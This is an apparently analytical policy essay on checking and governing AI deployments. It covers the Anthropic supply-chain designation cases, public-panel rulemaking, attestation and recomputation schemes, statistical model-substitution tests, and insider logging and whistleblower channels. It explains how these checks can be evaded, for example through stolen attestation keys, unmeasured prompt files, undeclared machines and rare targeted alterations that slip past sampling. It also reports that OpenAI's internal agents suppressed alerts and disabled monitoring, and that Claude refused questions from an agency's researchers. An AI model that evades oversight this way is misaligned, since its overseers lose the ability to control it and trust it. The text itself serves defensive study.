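The department also had a practical worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a live operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

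The courts split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued in part that Anthropic might tamper with its own models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once the model is running in a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

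On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) traces the difference between the rulings to the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore found it enough that Anthropic's training shaped what Claude would do and could constrain the department's operations, even without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

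On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone trying to prevent covert alteration. Anthropic announced its limits, and the department knew about them before it acted. A supplier that secretly trained a model to fail in certain operations would be far more dangerous. If the law treats both suppliers as the same kind of risk, a developer has less reason to disclose its limits. The department is right, though, that it can't tell from the weights what a model will refuse to do, and a promise from the supplier doesn't solve that.

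The case is also a setback for Forethought's proposal to restrain governments through contracts, which relied on a government being unable to change the terms on its own. The department could avoid the terms by excluding the supplier and announcing that it would sign only with companies that accept any lawful use. Contracts will restrain a powerful customer only if most of the good suppliers insist on similar terms.

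EFF, a digital-rights group, argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that the larger failure is Congress's, for leaving Americans' privacy to the whims of private companies. This seems right. The government's supporters don't want a company to set the limits, and Anthropic complains that the law is out of date. A law on buying and analysing personal data in bulk would address both complaints. Congress might instead vote to allow the surveillance, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to sell to the Defense Department on those terms. Even then, voters would know which members had allowed it and could vote them out.

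### Objections to letting the public decide

A new law can take years, and AI companies release new models every few months, so the rules should be quicker to tighten than to loosen. A board could ban a newly discovered use within days, with the ban expiring after, say, six months unless the legislature confirms it. People who want the model to do more than the rules allow can usually wait, except in a real emergency such as a war, which is when Forethought expects the least scrutiny. An emergency permission should therefore expire even sooner than a ban.

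Military use makes the rules harder to publish, because knowing exactly what a targeting system will refuse to do would help an enemy. Forethought proposes publishing a redacted spec and showing the full version to several independent groups, including legislators from every major party, so that the rules are confidential but not covert. This works less well if those legislators are forbidden to tell anyone about their concerns. They should at least be able to force a vote in closed session, and independent auditors should confirm that the redactions hide only what must stay secret.

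Critics can fairly say that neither panel represented the public. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and their polling firm couldn't balance the sample by race. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,002 would be small for this purpose, because each person voted on only some of the statements. Spread evenly over the 275 remaining statements, the 38,252 votes come to about 139 each, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a statement that divides people evenly. Some of the principles near the cut-off were therefore probably included or excluded by chance.

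With more money, organisers can fix much of this by recruiting more people, paying them for several days, explaining the technology to those who don't know it, and having everyone vote on the statements closest to the cut-off. Both companies also released their data, so critics can recount the votes by another method. The panels should be judged against the alternative, in which a few dozen employees, far less representative than either sample, set the rules.

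A representative panel could still vote to take away a minority's protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues multiplied the two groups' scores partly to prevent this, but the method protects a minority large enough to form its own group and does very little for a small one. For example, if 5% of each group, all of them disabled, reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

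The usual constitutional remedy is to prevent an ordinary majority from changing some protections, but this can again lock in the wishes of whoever wrote them. The rules most worth entrenching are therefore those that keep later amendment possible, such as the ban on secret loyalties, the right to read the spec and the ban on using the model to rig elections. A majority can still change any other rule, and a minority that loses one vote can try to win the next.

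It is harder to decide whose majority should count. A model that one company trains in one country may write briefings for ministries in 50 others. Huang and colleagues consulted only Americans and say that other publics would probably write a different constitution. OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries, but about a third of them lived in the United States. In the Anthropic dispute, Amodei objected to mass *domestic* surveillance but supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so his exception did not protect people outside the United States, many of whom use Claude.

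OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. This would suit questions of taste, such as how bluntly a model should discuss religion, but not protections against abuse, because a government could ask for a default that favours the ruling party. The hypothetical company could let each country's institutions choose the defaults for their own users and apply the entrenched rules everywhere. Its foreign customers would still have no vote on those rules. They could ask for seats on the board, and would be more likely to get them if they could switch to another supplier.

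## Proving that the approved model is the one running

Suppose the legislature and the board have adopted the invented company's usage rules, and the five key holders have signed a model trained on them. A ministry that asks for a briefing still can't tell whether the text came from the signed model, a cheaper one, or a copy that someone has since altered. The company could let the ministry inspect the weights, but they are its most valuable secret, and it would have to guard every extra copy.

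Researchers and companies have come up with four other ways to check, which differ mainly in what they ask the outsider to trust.

| Method | What the outsider has to trust | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation: the hardware signs a statement of what it is running | The chip makers, and everyone with physical access to the machines | In commercial use, mainly to protect privacy |
| Recording all of a cluster's traffic and recomputing samples | That no data bypasses the recorder, and that the outsider's own equipment works | Designed and partly simulated, but not built |
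| Purpose-built guarantee hardware | An open design, the factory that builds it, and the people who may approve updates | Proposed |
| Statistical tests through the ordinary interface | The tester's own copy of the claimed model, or a record of how it behaves | Research tools that work on some commercial services |

Cryptographic proofs are not yet a practical alternative because proving which model produced each answer would slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026).

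### From a key in the chip to a published hash

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that shields a computation from the machine's owner. At the invented company it could work like this:

1. The chip maker puts a unique secret key into each chip and signs a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. It combines the hashes into a value called a measurement, which no later program can reset.
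3. The startup program hashes the weights and the system prompt as it loads them. If either differs from the value in its own measured settings, it stops.
4. The ministry's software sends the machine a random number. The chip returns a report with that number, the measurement and its firmware versions, all signed with a key that the chip maker's certificate covers. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.
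5. The ministry's software checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the one the five key holders published. If everything matches, it encrypts the question so that only this protected environment can read it.

The ministry sees a few short hashes and never the weights. The company could keep its system prompt confidential in the same way, though it should add random characters before hashing it, or a rival could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. The encryption in the last step is essential because without it, the company could show the ministry a genuine report from one machine and send the question to another.

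Large models make this harder because they run on many graphics chips (GPUs). NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own keys and sign their own reports, which the main processor can collect and attach to its own report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to such designs, does not cover the security of the links between GPUs, so anyone building the invented company's service would have to secure those links separately.

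A measurement also covers only what its designers included. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, stressed gaps such as an unmeasured setting that changes how the software behaves. If the invented company read its system prompt from an unmeasured file, someone could repeat the Grok edit of May 2025 and every ministry would still receive a perfect report. Careless hashing of the weights could also let two different models share a hash.

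Somebody also has to read the software that runs the model, because approved weights don't help much if that software rewrites the answers. Publishing a hash of the program means little unless an outsider can confirm which source code produced it. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the program from that code and get an identical file. Gloria Z isn't sure that a company can keep the proprietary parts private without undermining the audit. The invented company could let the auditor on its panel read and rebuild the code in confidence, but the ministries would then have to trust the auditor.

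### Attestation in use

Apple has used attestation in a consumer service since 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log, and Apple can't remove a release from the log unnoticed. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. If its executives ordered a change to the software, Apple would have to log it, and researchers could examine it, though perhaps not until three months later.

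Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them.

Apple's system is also designed to prevent an attacker who controls one server from choosing whose requests reach it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the system that assigns servers gets no information about who is asking. Apple calls this target diffusion. It is meant to protect privacy, but it would also make it difficult to send one ministry's questions to a server with an altered model. An altered model could still recognise the ministry from its questions. For example, a request for a briefing on herring quotas probably comes from the fisheries ministry.

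In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the scheme would extend to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine involved. Components that could leak user data if compromised need attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers. InfoQ (2026) described the service as a preview that would expand over the summer, with an updated security guide due later in the year. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. An external auditor has validated its design, but Google lists further attestation for outsiders as future work.

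These services show that attestation can work at scale, but not yet that it can withstand a company that wants to deceive its own customers.

### The owner of the machine is a suspect

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed how someone with physical access to a server could attack its trusted execution environment. Some of these attacks recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with such a key can sign a report describing the approved model while running a different one. The researchers said the stolen keys also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs.

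The manufacturers had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes them. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a commercial AI service built on these chips, excludes attacks that need deep physical access.

This is a reasonable limit for a bank that rents a server and worries that an administrator at the cloud provider might snoop. The bank wrote the software and the cloud provider owns the machine, so each can check the other. The invented company both writes the software and owns the machines, so its chief executive can order changes to the software and can also send an engineer to physically tamper with the servers.

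The simplest remedy is to separate the two roles again. If the company served the ministries from another firm's data centre, its own staff would have no physical access to the chips, and the other firm's staff couldn't change the software without changing the measurement. A covert alteration would then usually need accomplices at both firms. This would cost much less than designing a new chip, although the company would have to trust its host not to steal the weights.

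Moving the machines doesn't remove the need to trust the chip makers. Anyone who can certify keys on a chip maker's behalf can produce valid reports for a machine that doesn't exist. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* relays an Ars Technica article on how heavily whole industries depend on the trusted execution environments of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. All three companies are American, so a ministry in another country also has to trust that the US government hasn't asked them to certify keys for it.

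Outsiders can't inspect the chips that provide trusted execution environments, because the designs and factories are closed. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with the technology, but not a hopeless one. Several projects publish open designs for security chips, and some Chromebooks already use one of them. An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, but it gives inspectors something to compare a chip with.

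### Recording everything and recomputing a sample

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway, described earlier as a way to block hidden messages, mainly to record evidence. It sits where a cluster's cables connect to the outside world and hashes all data going in and out. The outside verifier receives only the hashes, and the company stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and demands the matching data. The company hands it over inside a sealed facility, where computers rerun the recorded questions through the approved model and system prompt and compare the answers with the recorded ones. The verifier needs to learn only whether they match.

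Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, which have no electronics, copy the light in a cable, so the company can confirm that nothing except hashes leaves the recorder. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the company hasn't changed the hashes on the way out. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

The design assumes that no other route leads out of the cluster, so somebody has to watch the building for extra cables and radio transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated part of the gateway in software, and they leave the sealed facility to others.

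### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of all answers comes from an altered system and the verifier recomputes answers chosen at random. One checked answer has a chance of 1 − *f* of being unaltered. The chance that all *s* checked answers are unaltered is (1 − *f*)^*s*, so the verifier catches at least one altered answer with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*.

For 95% confidence, (1 − *f*)^*s* has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/*f* checks when *f* is small. The table applies this to a service that gives a billion answers a day.

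| Share of answers altered | Altered answers per day | Checks for 95% confidence | Share of a day's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | About 300 | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | About 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | About 3 million | 0.3% |
| 1 in 50 million | 20 | About 150 million | 15% |

A company that secretly moved a tenth of its customers to a cheaper model would be caught almost immediately. Rare, targeted alterations are harder to detect, and a careful attacker would choose them. Someone who slanted 20 ministry briefings a day would probably go undetected, because catching them would require recomputing 15% of everything the company produces, which no company will do.

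The verifier needs far fewer checks if it can guess the target. Say the ministries receive 100,000 of the billion answers. Twenty altered briefings are then one in 5,000, and about 15,000 checks are enough. The verifier could even recompute all 100,000, which is a ten-thousandth of the service's output. Each ministry should keep its own copy of what it received, so that the company can't substitute unaltered answers for checking.

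Checking the ministries separately does not protect targets that nobody thought of, such as a small software firm whose code ends up in a power station.

### False alarms and excuses

These sums treat every mismatch as an alteration, but small rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic can also change a word in an honest answer. If honest answers fail the check one time in 10,000 and one answer in a million is altered, three million checks would produce about 300 false alarms and an average of three real ones. The company could plausibly blame rounding for any of these mismatches.

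The solution is to make the recomputation exact. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many fast systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the software and the number of questions processed together stay the same. The company would have to log these details for each answer. Cankaya and colleagues also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software whose results don't depend on how many questions the chips process together, supposedly with little loss of speed. If the same is true of other companies' systems, this problem may be close to solved.

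A dishonest company could also blame broken machines for missing records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day, so missing records for 20 slanted briefings could easily pass as the result of such failures. But each briefing the ministry received was complete, so the machine can't have crashed halfway through writing it. The verifier should treat a missing record for a delivered answer as a failed check.

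### Machines that nobody declared

An attested machine can run more than one protected environment. Gloria Z points out that the software managing the machine could start a second one with a different model while the first keeps producing accurate reports. A ministry that verifies its own connection is safe from this, because only the environment it checked can read its question. An inspector who collects reports from a data centre has no such protection and may never learn that the second environment exists.

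Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre that has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and hides 1% of its capacity. Secretly training a large model on that 1% would be slow, taking about 100 days for 10²⁴ operations. But the same hidden capacity could covertly alter the invented model by training it on 48,000 poisoned examples in about 50 minutes.

Or the company could leave whole buildings out of its inventory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks, and reports from listed chips cannot help with the second. The paper suggests measuring a data centre's electricity use and comparing it with what its declared work should need. For hidden sites, it suggests using intelligence agencies, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers.

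Baker and colleagues had international treaties in mind and count only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A covert alteration may need only a few racks for an afternoon, which an electricity meter could easily miss. Whistleblowers are more promising, because someone has to install and run those racks. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, although their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The technical methods also help indirectly. A model altered on undeclared machines does no harm to the ministries until someone gives them access to it, and then its hash won't match the approved model's.

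### Hardware built for the purpose

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes building the checks into the machines from the start. The proposed system, FlexHEG, has two main parts. A Guarantee Processor next to each AI chip checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure around both protects them from physical tampering. In the strongest version, data must pass through the Guarantee Processor to reach the AI chip, so outsiders don't have to trust the chip's inner workings.

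The hypothetical company could set a rule that the chip may run only weights whose hash has been signed by three of the five key holders, including at least one from outside the company. If an engineer loaded any other weights, the chip would not run them. Attestation only lets a customer detect that the wrong model is running, whereas this rule could prevent the company from running it.

The rules can change only if enough of the people named in advance approve. The list of approvers is extremely valuable because it governs every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for back doors. Outsiders would still have to trust the factory or test samples of the chips it makes.

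The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the parts to their designs, and that chips without them would stay useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between 2030 and 2034 if manufacturers began at the end of 2026. Adding the parts to existing machines, for instance by replacing the component that connects each chip to the network, would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate those parts from the chip.

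Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for wide use by 2027 because companies were planning enormous data centres for the years up to 2030. The design is still a proposal, so meeting the 2027 date looks unlikely. They guess that buyers might accept a 1–2% price increase in normal circumstances and 5% if regulations required the hardware.

### Tests that users can run themselves

Most users can't inspect chips or demand recomputation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users see only a fixed interface, while many verification methods assume privileged access. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recognise a model from its answers alone.

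*API-TAIL* (2026) presents one of the most practical tests. It targets providers who advertise one model and quietly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests and calculates how improbable each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less probable, so the test first corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable and raises an alarm if there are too many.

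The test's highest false-alarm rate across 26 apparently honest commercial services was 6.9%. The researchers also mixed in answers from other models, in 16 combinations of models and settings.

| Share of answers from another model | Typical (median) detection rate | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 0% |
| 10% | 99% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 7% |

The zeros come from one case, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The test performs well for less than 16 cents in charges, but the false alarms would add up. If 100 ministries each tested a service running the approved model once a week, then at the worst of these false-alarm rates about seven would wrongly accuse it every week.

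The test is much less suited to detecting covert alteration. If one answer in a million is altered, 200 requests have a 0.02% chance of including one. An altered copy may also be even closer to the approved model than the previous release was. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, which the invented company keeps secret, so only the auditor could run the test, ideally while posing as an ordinary customer.

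The test also treats an undisclosed system prompt as legitimate and corrects for it. This is sensible in a test for cheap substitutes, since many honest providers add such a prompt. But somebody who repeated the Grok edit would change only the prompt, so the correction could remove the signal a ministry was looking for.

Other tests have different gaps. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers compressed and fine-tuned versions of a model as well as complete replacements, but it acknowledges earlier work showing that providers can evade tests by substituting at random. *API-TAIL* adapted the test to its own conditions and found that it never detected a 10% substitution. *API-TAIL* was evaluating a competitor to its own method, but it calibrated both on the same honest settings.

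*AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider, and instead examines which tools a model chooses when it works as an agent. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs it compared. The auditor could record how the approved model chooses tools and give the ministries that record instead of the weights. The company's software must not be able to recognise the test situations, because it could then send only those to the approved model.

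Users should run such tests anyway, since they are cheap and need nobody's permission. A failed test is a good reason to demand a recomputation, but a passed test is very weak evidence against tampering by a careful attacker.

### When a broken seal is enough

A determined state can probably open any sealed hardware, but Petrie and Aarne argue that for verification the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces. It doesn't have to be tamper-proof, because someone who has to stay hidden while tampering with many machines runs a high risk that an inspector will find one of them.

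If a company has tampered with 1% of its 10,000 machines, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has tampered with only one machine, the chance falls to 3%, yet that machine may be enough to slant one ministry's briefings.

Apple's target diffusion could close much of this gap. If the ministry's questions go to machines at random and the company can't steer them, one altered machine in 10,000 affects one briefing in 10,000. To slant half of the briefings, the company would have to alter about half of its machines, and seals and inspections are good at catching tampering on that scale. An inspector who opened ten machines at random would almost certainly find an altered one.

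The company could defeat this check by using a stolen signing key to make many machines pose as one genuine chip. The inspector would therefore need an inventory like Apple's ledger and a count of how often each key signs, and should visit any chip that seemed to be answering more questions than one chip could.

Tamper-evident seals deter only people who need to keep their tampering secret, so someone who no longer minds being caught can break them. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when anyone forces it open. Such an enclosure is harder to build and gives vandals an easy way to destroy expensive machines.

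### The right model may still be a bad one

If the ministry files the signed report with each briefing, it can later trace any briefing to the version that produced it. If it learned in October that a version released in March was compromised, it could list every briefing that came from that version and leave the others alone.

Attestation shows only which model is running, and recomputation shows only that this model wrote the answer. Neither shows whether the approved model already had a backdoor. NVIDIA says its protection doesn't stop malicious software supplied by the model provider, and the same is true of malicious weights. If someone planted a backdoor before the five key holders signed, every chip would correctly report the approved hash, and every ministry could confirm that it was using the approved model, even though that model contained the backdoor.

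## Checking that the usage rules bind insiders and governments too

By checking the hash, a ministry learns which model answered its own questions but nothing about the hypothetical company's other models. The company probably has several, including last year's version, next year's, and experimental copies that only staff can use. Some insiders may never face the refusals that enforce the usage rules for ordinary users of the released model.

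Some insiders use unrestricted versions of models, which Transformer calls "helpful-only". These versions have a legitimate purpose, because testing whether a model could design a weapon requires a copy that will try. Staff also use new models long before anyone outside sees them. Senior people can also grant exceptions, for instance by switching off the filters on one customer's account.

Forethought suggests that companies could avoid training any model versions without refusals. That would be hard to enforce because, as Forethought also notes, any further training can produce a model that breaks the spec, and technical staff do such training all the time. A more realistic aim is to prevent anyone from using such a version in secret.

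### Counting the versions and watching their use

The company needs an inventory of every version that can answer a question. Each entry should give the version's hash, its purpose, the people who may use it, the rules it doesn't follow and a date for deleting it. The outside auditor should hold a copy.

The auditor can look for missing log entries by comparing the chip-hours available with the chip-hours logged. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, which gives 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the logs account for all but 4,000. The missing hours equal about 167 chips running all day, so the auditor should ask how they were used. But one copy of the model might need only 16 chips, or 384 chip-hours a day. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimate, a cluster of this size has about five breakdowns a day. If each breakdown idles 16 chips for five hours, the daily loss is 400 chip-hours,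 which could conceal a secret copy for one person.

Logs of privileged use should therefore record who used which version, for what purpose and with whose approval. Forethought wants reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions, because a single request may look innocent by itself. The people and AI systems in the log must not be able to edit it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

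The invented company already sends its logs out over a one-way link. It should also number the entries and send a running count every minute, even when nobody is using a privileged version, so that any gap is a warning. The auditor and the regulator should each receive a copy and compare their totals.

Such logs can harm the people in them. A ministry's questions may contain citizens' medical or tax details, and an engineer may have asked an internal model how to report the chief executive. The company could keep full logs for privileged versions, which few people use, and much less detailed logs for ordinary customers. Overseers could first review only names, times and versions, and read a conversation only when two of them agree on a reason.

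The auditor should also test whether the model applies the rules equally. For example, the auditor could send 500 improper requests from a citizen's account and the same 500 from an account that looks like a minister's. Suppose the model complies once for the citizen and 12 times for the apparent minister. If the account made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about one test in 300. The auditor would then check whether the inventory lists an exception that explains the difference.

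*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Those procedures and controls need testing too. Forethought recommends a team that acts as an attacker and tries to obtain a version of the model without guardrails. At the invented company, someone on that team should call the operations desk, claim to speak for the chief executive and demand a copy.

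### Staff who report a problem

An engineer who has to set up a secret version of an AI system knows about it before any auditor does. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation, gives staff an anonymous hotline and confirms their right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so the process works less well for a complaint about the chief executive than for one about a colleague.

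AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI, cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The figure is weaker evidence that reporting internally is dangerous than it seems, because most whistleblowers may try their own employer first. If 95% did, internal reporters would be slightly under-represented in these cases.

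In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear is harmful whichever account is true.

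*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a better channel, though for a project run by the US government. A technical employee who objects on safety grounds would get a representative to argue the case, so the employee could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Forethought adds that AI systems could alert independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. This may be useful in the ordinary model, but anyone who can remove a model's refusals can probably remove this behavior too.

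### A minister and a chief executive ask together

Suppose the interior minister tells the invented company's chief executive that the ministry needs a copy of the model that refuses no requests and keeps no logs. The minister says the investigation is so sensitive that even a record of the questions would be dangerous. The chief executive agrees and passes the request to the head of operations.

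If the head of operations follows procedure, the request goes to the five key holders, because switching off the log changes the serving software. The two employees sign because their boss wants them to, and the regulator signs because the minister controls the regulator's budget. Those three signatures, one of them from outside the company, are enough for the change to pass. The other two key holders, the auditor and the private firms' representative, see the whole process but cannot block the change.

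The panel protects against a corrupt company or a corrupt government, but not against the two acting together. The company should therefore require more signatures for versions without refusals or logs. If four signatures were required, the company and government would also need the auditor or the firms' representative. If each of those two has the 10% chance of being corrupt used earlier, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 19%. If all five signatures were required, both would have to be corrupt, and the chance falls to 1%. Absences would often delay requests that need all five signatures, but very few people have an honest and urgent need for an unlogged model.

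The pair might then avoid the panel and have an engineer start the copy quietly.

| Check | Would it notice? | Who would be told | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders' vote | Only if the pair ask for approval | All five holders | Any holder, if all five must sign |
| Hash check when the software loads | Yes, unless someone has replaced the software | Everyone who receives the log | Nobody needs to, because the copy won't start |
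| Running count of log entries | Yes, on a declared machine whose logging stops | Auditor and regulator | Neither; they can only raise the alarm |
| Accounting for chips | Probably not, for a single copy | Auditor | Nobody |
| Engineers who do the work | Yes | Whoever they dare to tell | Each of them, at the risk of dismissal |
| The model's own refusals | No, since this version has none | Nobody | Nobody |

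The engineers are the best check if the pair use an undeclared machine. If the job needs eight people and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If AI agents do most of the work and only two people know, that chance falls to 36%.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, and in this case the regulator answers to one of the suspects. The auditor and the engineers should therefore be able to go to a legislative committee with members from every major party, and the committee should be able to ask a court to shut the copy down. If the minister can lawfully order everyone to keep quiet, the law must exempt reports to this committee so that engineers don't commit a crime by making them.

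Existing arrangements inside companies are weaker than this. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the leadership had made the improper request, only the committee would be left to refuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board of a government project binding authority over decisions such as training new models or extending a system's permissions. A similar outside body would suit the invented company too.

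### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access and would publish its results.

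OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, but on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. If employees who aren't on an approved list contact the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI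 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, which seems right.

The assignments matter even more than the access. Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. These are good questions about models that defy the company, but a model given a loyalty on the chief executive's orders would not be defying the company's leadership. No published assignment at OpenAI includes finding out who has been using versions of the models that don't refuse requests.

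Apollo also could not easily publish a tip from an engineer. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

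That last right has a precedent in a pilot study from early 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on the companies' judgement of what to leave out.

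### What the law and the White House accord require

In late September six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The commitments cover models during training and after release, and focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A chief executive who misuses a model that works as intended would not clearly break any of these commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

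Illinois went further in July with SB 315, the first American law to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the invented model took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would just qualify.

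From 2028 such a company must publish a plan that covers, among other things, risks from internal use and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use risks, normally every three months. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. But the plan need only cover catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few kinds of incident. An unauthorised change to the weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Slanted briefings would meet neither test, and if the chief executive ordered them, the change to the weights might not count as unauthorised.

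The bill binds governments even less. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it defines developers as only people and nongovernmental organisations, so a government that trained its own model would have no duties under the bill.

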